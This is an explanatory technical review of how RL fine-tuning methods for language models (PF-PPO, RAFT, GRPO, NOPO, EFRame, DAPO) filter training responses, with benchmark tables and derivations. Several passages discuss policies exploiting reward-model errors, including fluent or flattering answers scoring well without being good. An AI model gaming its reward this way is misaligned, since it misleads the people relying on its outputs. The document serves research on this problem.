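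Best-random solved about four more problems than five-response PPO on HumanEval, three more on MBPP and five more on LeetCode. Because the benchmarks are small, each HumanEval score has a standard error of about 3 points and each LeetCode score nearly 4. The methods were tested on the same problems, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than those errors suggest. But the paper reports only one score per method on each benchmark, the best of five epochs, which favors methods whose results fluctuate. Its second table also lists five-response PPO at 80.8 on HumanEval, which would cut best-random's lead there from 2.7 points to 2.1.

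The 7.9% improvement on HumanEval reported in the abstract matches best-random's relative gain over Magicoder, an earlier model of similar size. Best-random's relative gain over five-response PPO is 3.4%.

The experiments lack a random-drop control, which would keep two of the five responses at random, so smaller or fewer updates may account for some of the gain. But PF-PPO used less training data per round, so extra training cannot explain its lead.

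Best-of-$N$ filtering eliminated most of PPO's gains, leaving the model only 1.6 points above the starting model on LeetCode. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs bad responses for contrast. The failure could also be due to the critic training only on top-ranked responses, so that its value estimates reflect only those responses.

The HumanEval training curves offer some evidence that PF-PPO works by avoiding unreliable scores. PF-PPO and five-response PPO reached similar rewards on unfiltered responses, but PF-PPO solved more problems, which is consistent with it exploiting the reward model's errors less.

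The other is the larger gain on LeetCode, where the reward model was less accurate. Best-random fits that account, but best-worst beat five-response PPO on LeetCode by only 0.6 points (about one problem), even though best-worst had the highest $R^2$ of any filter.

### Thresholds and soft weights

Zhang and colleagues also tried filters that use scores instead of ranks. Their threshold filters keep responses that score above a cut-off. Some also keep either a random half of the rest or the responses that score below a second, lower cut-off. Their soft filter draws responses with weights proportional to $|R|^k$, where $R$ lies between −1 and 1. A score of 0.9 gets three times the weight of a score of 0.3 when $k=1$, and 27 times the weight when $k=3$.

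| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all five responses | 80.8 | 75.0 | 0.886 |
| Above cut-off only | 80.5 | 71.2 | 0.621 |
| Above cut-off, plus random others | 81.9 | 75.3 | 0.889 |
| Above cut-off, plus lowest scores | 81.7 | 75.4 | 0.927 |
| Soft weights, $k=1$ | 81.0 | 74.2 | 0.926 |
| Soft weights, $k=2$ | 81.3 | 75.4 | 0.939 |
| Soft weights, $k=3$ | 81.9 | 76.5 | 0.946 |

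Keeping only high-scoring responses again did worst, especially on MBPP, where it barely improved on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues judge the rank-based filters best overall and suggest that ranks are less sensitive to how a particular reward model distributes its scores. The rank-based filters' advantage is small, and soft weights with $k=3$ had the best MBPP score.

A clearer reason to prefer ranks is that scores for different prompts share no common scale, so a single cut-off can remove every response to a prompt that happens to receive low scores. Soft weights have a similar weakness, because adding a constant to the scores changes which ones lie near zero.

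*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a related problem with a filter that combines final-answer checks with a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. When the filter ranked correct and incorrect solutions together, it removed too many of the incorrect ones, even after the step scores were centered on the batch average. Ranking the two groups separately reduced this bias.

The open-source training library verl announced support for PF-PPO in May 2025, and the notice still appears with version 0.9.1. Its resampling function weights responses by the square of their score unless the user selects a best-worst or best-random option. The function finds the highest and lowest of all the scores it receives, then draws responses with replacement to fill a buffer of the original size, so this step does not reduce the number of training passes.

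With five responses to one prompt, the best-random option draws the top response half the time, as in the paper. With a whole buffer of 512 responses and no tied scores, it would draw the top response under 1% of the time, and the best-worst option would fill the new buffer with copies of two responses. With right-or-wrong rewards, best-worst would exclude nothing, because every score is either the highest or the lowest. Anyone using the function therefore needs to check which responses the trainer passes to it.

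### Maths problems and the noise explanation

If PF-PPO works by avoiding unreliable rewards, it should help little when the rewards are exact. Zhang and colleagues' maths experiments partly test this. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model using either a learned reward model, an exact checker that compares the final answer with the known one, or a combination of the two. They then tested it on two sets of Chinese primary-school problems, Ape210K and CMATH. Each cell shows accuracy with PPO, then with best-random.

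| Reward | Ape210K | CMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 84.1 → 86.2 | 92.3 → 95.1 |
| Exact checker | 82.1 → 83.8 | 90.8 → 91.2 |
| Combination | 83.9 → 84.3 | 93.1 → 94.2 |

Filtering raised the Ape210K score by 1.7 points with the exact checker. Reward noise can't explain that gain. The checker may reward faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, but the benchmark also counts such answers as correct.

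The simplest alternative explanation is that the baseline was PPO with one response per prompt. On HumanEval, moving from one response to five added 2.1 points without any filter, so the same change could account for the whole gain here.

The filter may also shift attention towards harder problems. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a share $m$ of the kept responses are correct, and the critic has learned to predict $m$. Then, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the average update per kept response is

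$$\frac{m(1-m)}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

By direct calculation, best-random with five responses multiplies the gradient by 1.9 for a problem with $p=0.1$ and by 0.65 for one with $p=0.9$. The harder problem's influence relative to the easier one therefore grows almost threefold, even when the rewards are noiseless. Whether this shift helps depends on the mix of problems.

The filter helped most with the learned reward model on both benchmarks, which favors the noise explanation. But on Ape210K it helped least with the combined reward, which still includes the learned model's errors. The exact checker also produced lower accuracy than the learned model, with or without the filter, so less noise did not mean better training. A learned model can rank one correct answer above another, which may provide useful information that a checker doesn't.

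Zhang and colleagues then tested a broader mix of tasks with Doubao-25k, a model from ByteDance's Doubao family, again using plain PPO as the baseline.

| Task | Test questions | Accuracy with PF-PPO | Change from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1,203 | 48.9 | +2.3 |
| Knowledge | 775 | 47.3 | +1.9 |
| Instruction following | 1,525 | 49.6 | +1.7 |
| Language understanding | 680 | 63.8 | +1.6 |
| Maths | 1,759 | 69.7 | +1.1 |
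| Complex tasks | 2,990 | 9.5 | +1.0 |
| Science and engineering | 4,466 | 54.7 | −0.1 |
| Code | 3,933 | 55.8 | −0.2 |

Scores rose in six of the eight areas but fell by 0.2 points in code, the area the method had become known for. The two areas without a gain had the largest test sets. Pooling all 17,331 questions gives an average gain of about 0.7 points.

The paper treats any change above 0.5 points as statistically significant, but that threshold is too low. The knowledge score, for example, has a standard error of about 1.8 points, as large as the reported gain. All eight tests measure whether answers are correct. The instruction-following test comes closest to measuring alignment, but none tests whether the model is honest or avoids harm.

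### Later tests on dialogue

Zhang and colleagues expect middling scores to be unreliable for helpfulness and harmlessness too, because responses that people find hard to judge should also be hard for a reward model to judge. They did not test this. High scores may be less reliable in conversation than in code, since a fluent or flattering answer can score well without being good.

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. It applied the best-random and best-worst filters to GRPO instead of PPO, on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. One set of runs used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless dialogue, with a learned reward model. Another used competition maths with an exact checker. For dialogue, a separate language model, Qwen-Max, compared pairs of responses in both orders and scored them from 0 to 1.

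Their comparison also includes Xu and colleagues' filter for varied rewards and two other existing methods. One, SEED-GRPO, makes smaller updates when the policy's answers to a prompt differ widely in meaning. The other, from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), keeps every response but passes the rewards through an S-shaped curve that compresses extreme values.

| Method | Dialogue, 1.7B | Dialogue, 4B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B |
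|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered GRPO | 0.835 | 0.867 | 39.8 | 54.8 |
| Best-random | 0.856 | 0.877 | 38.3 | 54.4 |
| Best-worst | 0.840 | 0.866 | 38.8 | 53.0 |
| Most varied rewards | 0.834 | 0.859 | 39.6 | 55.1 |
| SEED-GRPO | 0.842 | 0.874 | 40.1 | 55.6 |
| Compressed rewards | 0.849 | 0.876 | 39.3 | 55.0 |
| GEOALIGN | 0.889 | 0.889 | 40.4 | 55.9 |

Best-random improved dialogue at both sizes, while best-worst made almost no difference. On maths, both filters did worse than unfiltered GRPO at both sizes. These results fit the idea that filtering helps when rewards are noisy and hurts when they are exact. The maths result also casts doubt on the earlier gain with an exact checker, because GRPO's baseline already used 16 responses per prompt, so extra responses could not have made the filter look better.

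In the 1.7-billion-parameter dialogue runs, best-random's final reward-model score was slightly lower than unfiltered GRPO's (0.0832 against 0.0839), but its judge score was higher. A filter that reduces overfitting to the reward model should have this effect, although the judge is also a language model rather than a person.

The gains differed between the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the dialogue data. With the larger model, best-random raised harmlessness from 0.878 to 0.907 but lowered helpfulness from 0.856 to 0.847. The smaller model improved mostly in helpfulness.

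Zhou and colleagues report only one full run for each PF-PPO filter, so small differences should be interpreted cautiously. Changing one threshold in their own method moved its maths score between 39.5 and 40.4. They also apply filters designed for PPO to an algorithm without a critic, and they evaluate the final models without checking whether middling reward scores for dialogue really are the least reliable.

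Compressing extreme rewards helped on dialogue almost as much as best-random did, although the two methods are based on nearly opposite assumptions about high scores. Best-random gives the top-scoring response extra weight, while compression reduces the advantage of an unusually high score. Best-random's improvement on dialogue is therefore weak evidence that high scores are more reliable than others.

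Zhou and colleagues also corrupted rewards deliberately. In maths, flipping 5% of the right-or-wrong rewards lowered unfiltered GRPO's score by 2.8 points, best-random's by 1.1 and best-worst's by 3.7. Best-random then scored slightly higher than unfiltered GRPO, 37.2 to 37.0. In dialogue, they gave some below-average responses the highest score in their group and some above-average ones the lowest. With 10% of rewards corrupted this way, best-worst's reward-model score fell the most and unfiltered GRPO's the least.

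Flipped rewards can explain best-worst's losses. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and one reward is flipped, that answer looks like the only success, and best-worst gives it half the weight instead of a sixteenth. Best-random would do the same, so its resilience on maths is harder to explain. Both filters depend on the reward errors being in the middle of the scale, but these experiments put them at the ends.

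GEOALIGN, Zhou and colleagues' own method, doesn't assume that high scores are reliable. For each pair of responses to a prompt, it subtracts the policy's internal representation of the lower-scoring response from that of the higher-scoring one. A small network learns to project these differences into a space where most of them point in similar directions. GEOALIGN then finds their average direction and flags the responses whose differences deviate from it most, including high-scoring ones. Deliberately corrupted responses were overrepresented among those with the largest deviations.

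The method replaces each flagged response with another response to the same prompt. On maths with the smaller model, replacement scored 40.4, giving flagged responses zero weight scored 40.0, no filtering scored 39.8, and dropping flagged responses scored 39.4. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low score from dropping responses to smaller groups, which distort GRPO's normalization. The differences are small, but they suggest that the way flagged responses are removed can cancel the benefit of identifying them correctly.

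### Uncertainty and disagreement

How high a response scores is only an indirect sign of whether the score is wrong. A more direct approach is to train several reward models, perhaps from different random starting points, and discard responses whose scores vary widely between models. Unlike PF-PPO, this filter could reject a top-ranked response and keep a middling one that all the models score similarly.

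A filter that discards responses on which reward models disagree can't catch errors that the models share. If the people who supplied the preferences favored long answers, every reward model trained on those preferences may overrate length. Such errors don't average out with more data, so the filter may miss the ones that most need removing. It may also discard unusual responses, including some that are better than the policy's normal answers, because the reward models were trained on few like them.

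Discarding a response with an uncertain score also has a different effect from penalizing it. Suppose several reward models give a response an average score of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the critic predicted 0.6. Ordinary PPO would use an advantage of 0.6 and make the response more likely. A filter sets the advantage to zero, so the response doesn't directly change the policy. Subtracting the standard deviation from the score gives an advantage of −0.2, which makes the response less likely. Of the two methods, only the penalty directly steers the policy away from regions where the scores can't be trusted.

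AdvPO, the method in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, uses uncertainty estimates to limit how far the policy can exploit an unreliable reward. It improved results on helpful-and-harmless dialogue and on summarization in an evaluation that involved people. That evaluation is closer to a test of alignment than PF-PPO's coding benchmarks, but the results support using uncertainty in training, not discarding responses specifically.

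SEED-GRPO, one of the methods Zhou and colleagues compared, uses the policy's uncertainty instead of the reward model's. It was the only existing method in their table to beat unfiltered GRPO in all four settings, by 0.007 on both dialogue tests and by 0.3 and 0.8 points on maths. When the policy is uncertain, SEED-GRPO scales down the updates for the whole prompt, which preserves the contrast between good and bad responses that best-of-$N$ removes. But a policy that gives the same wrong answer every time appears certain, so SEED-GRPO does not scale down the updates even if the reward model scores that answer highly.

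## What low-reward responses contribute

The simplest way to filter a buffer is to discard the low-reward responses. PF-PPO's best-of-$N$ filter did this with reward-model scores and lost most of PPO's gains. The same approach works much better with exact right-or-wrong rewards, at least when the policy gets one attempt at each problem. Its main drawback is that the policy's answers become less varied.

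### Training on successes only

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies the standard version, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). The policy generates several responses per prompt, and a checker or reward model picks the highest-scoring ones. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce those responses, as it would with human-written examples. The cycle repeats with the updated policy.

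RAFT resembles many other methods. In expert iteration, a 2017 method for board games, a network imitates the moves found by a slower search. STaR trains a language model on its own correct solutions but restarts from the original model each round. Best-of-$N$ distillation trains the policy to imitate the best of its own $N$ responses, so that a single sample resembles the best of several. Lambert lists WebGPT and the Llama 2 chat models among the systems that used this kind of rejection sampling. *BRiTE* (2025) treats these methods as a form of expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between guessing hidden variables (here, the reasoning behind a correct answer) and fitting the model to those guesses.

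PPO directly lowers the probability of failed responses, while RAFT lowers it only as a side effect of raising the probability of successful ones. Suppose the policy can continue a solution with three tokens, which have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third leads to a wrong answer. If the policy samples the first token and RAFT reinforces it, the three logits change in proportion to +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, so the other good token's logit falls more than the bad one's. If the policy instead samples the third token and PPO penalizes it, the changes are proportional to +0.5, +0.3 and −0.8, so the logits of both good tokens rise. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses this asymmetry to explain why learning from failures preserves variety.

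However, the two updates are identical when averaged over all the tokens the policy might sample. Both come to +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. The probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to one, so raising the total probability of right answers is the same objective as lowering the total probability of wrong ones. This direct calculation assumes fresh samples, no baseline and the same divisor for both averages. The difference must therefore come from sampling noise and details such as clipping.

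Sampling noise can reduce variety even when a policy is always right. Suppose the policy gives one correct answer 60% of the time and a different correct answer 40% of the time. RAFT's average update is zero, but each update raises the probability of whichever answer the policy sampled, so over many updates the policy tends to drift towards one of them. Failure-only training makes no update because there are no failures. PPO makes almost none either, if its critic correctly predicts success.

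### RAFT against GRPO and PPO

Xiong and colleagues compared these methods on maths problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In each round, they drew 1,024 problems from a set of about 860,000 and generated four responses to each. They tuned the batch sizes and learning rate separately for every algorithm, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

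RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. Reinforce adds wrong answers to the training data, with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and uses no baseline. Reinforce-Rej is Reinforce without the prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. Iterative DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The last column gives the Llama model's average over the same three benchmarks.

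| Method | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Qwen average | Llama average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 | – |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 | 28.4 |
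| Reinforce-Rej | 81.9 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ discards every failed response, yet it came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama, and it beat PPO on both. The scores have no error bars, so the order of the top three methods means little. RAFT++ needed clipping, since a version with the importance-sampling ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

GRPO's advantage over RAFT++ is clearer in the training curves than in the final scores. RAFT++ learned faster for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++ lost entropy much faster than GRPO. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, which affects how varied its responses are. When responses vary little, the policy rarely finds new solutions to learn from.

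To test this explanation, Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit for the Llama model from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets a token's probability rise by 28% instead of 20% before clipping takes effect. The change stabilized entropy and improved the later part of training. It did this without adding failed responses to the training data, so learning from failures is not the only way to preserve variety.

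### Which prompts are worth removing

Reinforce scored below RAFT++ by 2.2 points on Qwen and 3.4 on Llama, so adding failures in this crude way lowered performance. An ablation on the Llama model traced most of the loss to prompts whose four responses were all wrong, and removing them raised the training reward substantially. Removing prompts whose responses were all correct did little by itself. Removing both kinds gave slightly higher reward and steadier entropy, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation added almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO beats Reinforce mainly because it ignores all-wrong prompts.

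That conclusion depends on Reinforce having no baseline. When all four responses to a prompt fail, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four at full strength, with no successful response to reinforce. GRPO already gives them an advantage of zero, and in PPO a critic that predicts failure makes their advantages small. Removing these prompts would therefore help GRPO or PPO much less.

In the ablation, subtracting the mean reward within each prompt did not raise the reward, even though it also gives all-wrong prompts an advantage of zero, and it made the policy drift further from its starting point. Mean subtraction and Reinforce-Rej differ on prompts with both correct and incorrect responses. If one response in four is correct, Reinforce-Rej gives it a weight of 1 and each incorrect response −1, so the failures outweigh the success three to one. Mean subtraction gives weights of 1.5 and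 −0.5, which balance. It is unclear why the unbalanced version did better.

Reinforce-Rej still trains on failed responses when the same prompt also produced a successful one. It scored 0.3 and 0.9 points above RAFT++, so training on them did no visible harm and may have helped a little.

### Training on failures only

Zhu and colleagues tried the opposite filter, keeping only the failures, and compared it with keeping only the successes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem, and measured Pass@$k$, the share of problems that the policy solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Each cell below gives Pass@1, then Pass@256.

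| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Successes only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| Both, successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

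On single attempts, training only on failures raised the MATH score by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO, without reinforcing a correct answer. Training only on successes gave the best results on AIME and AMC but the lowest MATH score among the trained models.

The order changed at 256 attempts, where success-only training fell below the untrained model on all three benchmarks and failure-only training matched or beat the untrained model. MATH provides the strongest evidence, because the two filters differ by only three problems on AIME, which has 30, and on AMC, which has 40. Entropy fell quickly in success-only training and stayed close to the untrained model's level in failure-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

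Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Failure-only training raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with reasoning on. GRPO reached 93.9%, but success-only training brought no improvement. The model already had the ability, and penalizing its mistakes brought it out, while reinforcing its successes strengthened the weaker way it was already answering.

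The comparison is not perfectly matched, because PPO and GRPO used a small KL penalty and the two filtered versions had none. Training only on failures deteriorated after several hundred gradient steps, but the version that kept successes at one-tenth weight did not.

Many-attempt accuracy matters when something can pick out the right answer, such as software tests. It also matters for further training, since GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the policy never solves. Pass@1 matters more to someone who asks once, but a policy can lose variety without a drop in Pass@1, even when the algorithm uses every response. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised Pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut Pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to finite samples.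 A correct but rare solution isn't reinforced until it appears in the buffer, and the policy can settle on something else before then.

### Later tests of failure-only training

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found that the result held only partly, on one of them. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, training on only successes or only failures improved the training reward, though less than using all the responses did. On a distilled DeepSeek model, both filters damaged reasoning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, success-only training taught the model to guess answers without working them out, and failure-only training eventually produced garbled text. Penalizing likely tokens moves probability to other tokens, and without successes nothing steers it towards sensible text.

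Giving failures more weight while keeping the successes works better. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the one-tenth weighting beat DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, by 0.8 to 1.2 points of average accuracy on all three models. When they varied the weights on the Qwen maths model, giving successes half the weight of failures worked best. Their own method instead doubles the weight of individual tokens that are unlikely in successes or likely in failures, then phases out the extra weight over 200 steps. It beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points, although they chose each model's checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks.

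Weighting failures heavily can still make training unstable. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports two runs that emphasized failures and used identical settings. One stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about step 78.

NOPO, a November 2026 method, addresses this instability. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) also give a different reason for ignoring successes, which is that some checkers can prove an answer wrong but not right. A program that fails a public test is certainly faulty, but in their coding benchmarks, between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were faulty too.

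NOPO trains only on failures and weights each one by the share of responses to the same prompt that passed. If four of 16 responses passed, each failure gets a weight of 0.25. If none passed, the weight is zero, so NOPO also discards the all-wrong prompts that hurt Reinforce. When Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on one coding benchmark and tested it on three others, this weighting raised average Pass@16 from 38.5% to 41.4%.

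The table shows how far single-attempt and many-attempt accuracy can diverge. It gives the percentage of CodeContests problems that the same model solved.

| Attempts | Untrained | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| 16 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 67.0 |

NOPO gained less than two points at one attempt, matched GRPO at four and scored far higher at 512. This evaluation used the training problems, but with about 12 tests per problem, compared with about two for the training reward. On three coding benchmarks that the model had not trained on, NOPO averaged 29.5% at 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model. For methods that trained mostly on failures, Xu and colleagues also had to monitor training for runaway entropy and keep the last checkpoint before it appeared.

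### Dropping failures only on hard prompts

In *EFRame*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) keep ordinary failures and drop failures only on hard prompts that receive extra samples. They built the method on GRPO and tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images as well as text. The policy first writes five responses per problem. If all five fail, it writes 20 more at a higher sampling temperature, which makes them more varied. EFRame keeps the successes among those 20 and discards the failures, which removes over 95% of the extra responses. Unlike standard PPO, it stores responses with large advantages and reuses them in later rounds.

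Suppose one of the 20 extra responses is right. GRPO gives it an advantage of about 4.36 and each of the 19 failures about −0.23. Together, the failures carry as much weight as the success, but each rules out only one of many possible wrong solutions. Wang and colleagues argue that so many weak signals add noise and obscure the rare success. Skipping the failures also saves computation.

On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, accuracy rose from 38.4% before training to 50.8% with GRPO and 55.2% with EFRame. The paper reports a 36.5% improvement because EFRame's gain of 16.8 points was that much larger than GRPO's gain of 12.3. Across four other benchmarks, EFRame averaged 55.1% and GRPO averaged 54.2%. EFRame took 35% longer per training step, and much of its advantage could come from the extra samples on hard problems.

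The ablation separates the effect of the filter from that of the extra samples, although Wang and colleagues report only training curves for it, without final scores. Keeping the failures from the extra samples raised accuracy on the training problems early on but barely changed it on the test problems, and made training less stable. Because this version generated the same kinds of extra samples, the ablation is better evidence for the filter than the comparison with GRPO. It doesn't show that all the failures had to be discarded, since keeping a random few, or giving them less weight as NOPO does, might have worked as well.

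Without the stored responses, EFRame did worse than ordinary GRPO. Training on rare successes raised entropy until the policy became erratic, whereas RAFT++'s entropy fell. According to an approximate formula that Wang and colleagues cite, entropy falls when the responses with high advantages are already likely and rises when they are unlikely. This explains the difference, because RAFT++ reinforces every success, including the many that the policy already produces often, while EFRame's extra successes are improbable by design. Success-only training therefore reduces variety when successes are common but can increase it when they are rare.

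### When failures carry information

Most of these methods treat failures as useful when the same prompt also produced successes, and as mostly noise when it produced few or none. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) tested how many failures from a larger teacher model to include alongside two correct responses per prompt. Adding one failure raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.40 points and accuracy over 32 attempts by 2.03. Adding a second lowered them by 0.45 and 1.70.

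The kind of failure also matters. Nearly correct responses improved both measures in the same study, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model learned much more from nearly correct responses than from random wrong ones. But penalizing a whole nearly correct response also penalizes its many good steps. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes search agents whose training collapsed for this reason.

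Successful responses to a prompt partly protect the steps they share with failed ones. In a GRPO group with two right answers and six wrong ones, the advantages sum to zero, so if all eight responses are equally long and open with the same step, their effects on that step's probability cancel out. If the model trained only on the failures, all six would lower that probability.

Discarding failures usually discards the more varied part of the buffer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successes and failures on the same questions and found higher token-level entropy in the failures for all 12 trained models, though the difference was clear in only ten. The higher entropy shows that the policy was less certain when it produced the failures, but each failure did not necessarily try a different approach.

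Failed responses used in training should also be recent. Once the policy has learned to avoid a mistake, penalizing an old example of it does little to improve the policy and can shift probability towards responses that are already likely. NOPO reduces the penalty as a failed response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. At its default setting, a response whose log-probability has fallen by 20 gets about a quarter of the original penalty.

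Labelling errors can favor either keeping or discarding failures, depending on the type of error. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) deliberately mislabelled responses while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Marking 10% of right answers as wrong lowered average accuracy from 48.4% to 47.8% and accuracy over 32 attempts from 70.1% to 69.3%. Marking 10% of wrong answers as right lowered them further, to 46.8% and 67.7%. If a checker mostly errs by accepting wrong answers, the responses it marks wrong are labelled more accurately than those it marks right. If it rejects correct answers because of their format, discarding failures avoids penalizing good responses.

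*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested higher error rates on coding tasks and warns against inferring a general preference between the two kinds of error. The best test reward during training was 0.892 with both rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%. With both at 50%, the labels are no better than coin flips, but the best reward was still 0.781, which means much of the score did not depend on accurate labels.

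A reward model's scores have no natural dividing line between success and failure. As Zhu and colleagues point out, PPO often subtracts the batch average, so the same response can count as good in one batch and bad in another. This makes Zhu and colleagues' results hard to transfer to RLHF. *Back to Basics* (2024) offers more direct evidence from human-feedback tasks. It compared RAFT, which kept only the top response, with RLOO, which uses every response and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. With four responses per prompt, RLOO had the higher win rate in all three settings (77.9% versus 73.2%, 43.7% versus 42.1%, and 64.1% versus 63.3%). With two responses per prompt, it led by 2.1, 9.9 and 3.8 percentage points.

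In safety training, the effect of discarding failures may depend mostly on how often they occur. By the $(1-p)$ result, discarding them removes little of the expected gradient on a maths problem that the policy rarely solves. On a prompt that the policy answers safely 99% of the time, the same filter removes 99% of the expected gradient, leaving little signal to correct the rare unsafe response. None of these maths and coding studies tested the second case.

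## Dropping responses that are uninformative, cut off or out of date

If a policy answers a prompt safely 99% of the time, a group of eight responses will usually contain no failure, which gives GRPO no training signal. Some filters remove groups without a signal, whether the responses are good or bad. Others remove responses that hit the length limit or were written by an older copy of the policy. Many of these filters are mainly meant to save computation, so a faster run does not necessarily produce a better model.

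### Groups in which every response earns the same reward

In GRPO, if all $G$ responses to a prompt earn the same reward, each reward equals the group average and every advantage is exactly zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so training code adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

When the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the responses in a group of $G$ all succeed or all fail with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight responses, that is under 1% at $p=0.5$, 43% at $p=0.9$ and 92% at $p=0.99$, so these groups become more common as the policy's success rate on its training problems approaches 1. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with GRPO and found that late in training only about 20% of prompts still produced mixed rewards.

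PPO's critic does not produce exact zeros. It predicts the reward before seeing how the response ends, so if it predicts 0.9 and all eight responses succeed, each gets an advantage of about 0.1. Those small positive advantages help balance the large negative ones that failures receive in other rounds. Removing same-reward groups from PPO therefore changes the expected gradient, but only slightly. With an exact critic, the share that remains is

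$$1-(1-p)\,p^{G-1}-p\,(1-p)^{G-1}$$

With eight responses per prompt, this direct calculation never gives less than 95%.

A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, but GRPO can magnify a tiny difference. If half the responses to a prompt score 0.70 and half score 0.71, dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages into −1 and 1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. A filter that drops only groups whose scores are all equal would keep this group, although the difference may be noise. In RLHF, the filter would need to require a minimum spread of scores instead.

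GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss separately, so a group with zero advantages still pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and dropping the group removes that pull. In PPO, the penalty is part of the reward, so responses with equal scores can have different rewards. With $\beta=0.05$, two responses that both score 1 get rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 if their log-probabilities are 2 and 10 higher than under the reference model.

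### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known filter for same-reward groups, dynamic sampling. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the filter drops every prompt whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, and the policy keeps generating until the batch is full of mixed groups. With no KL penalty in DAPO, the dropped groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient. Yu and colleagues left the penalty out because they expect a reasoning model to move far from its starting point anyway.

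When dynamic sampling refills the batch, the expected gradient keeps its direction and grows by a factor of $1/q$, where $q$ is the share of groups that are mixed, leaving aside clipping and differences in response length. The main benefit is less noise, much as with a larger batch. Without refilling, only about 102 prompts contribute to the gradient in a batch of 512 with 20% mixed groups, and the average over them has 2.2 times the standard error of an average over 512.

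Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems with integer answers, adding one technique at a time. The table gives accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + masking of cut-off responses | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for long responses | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
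| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

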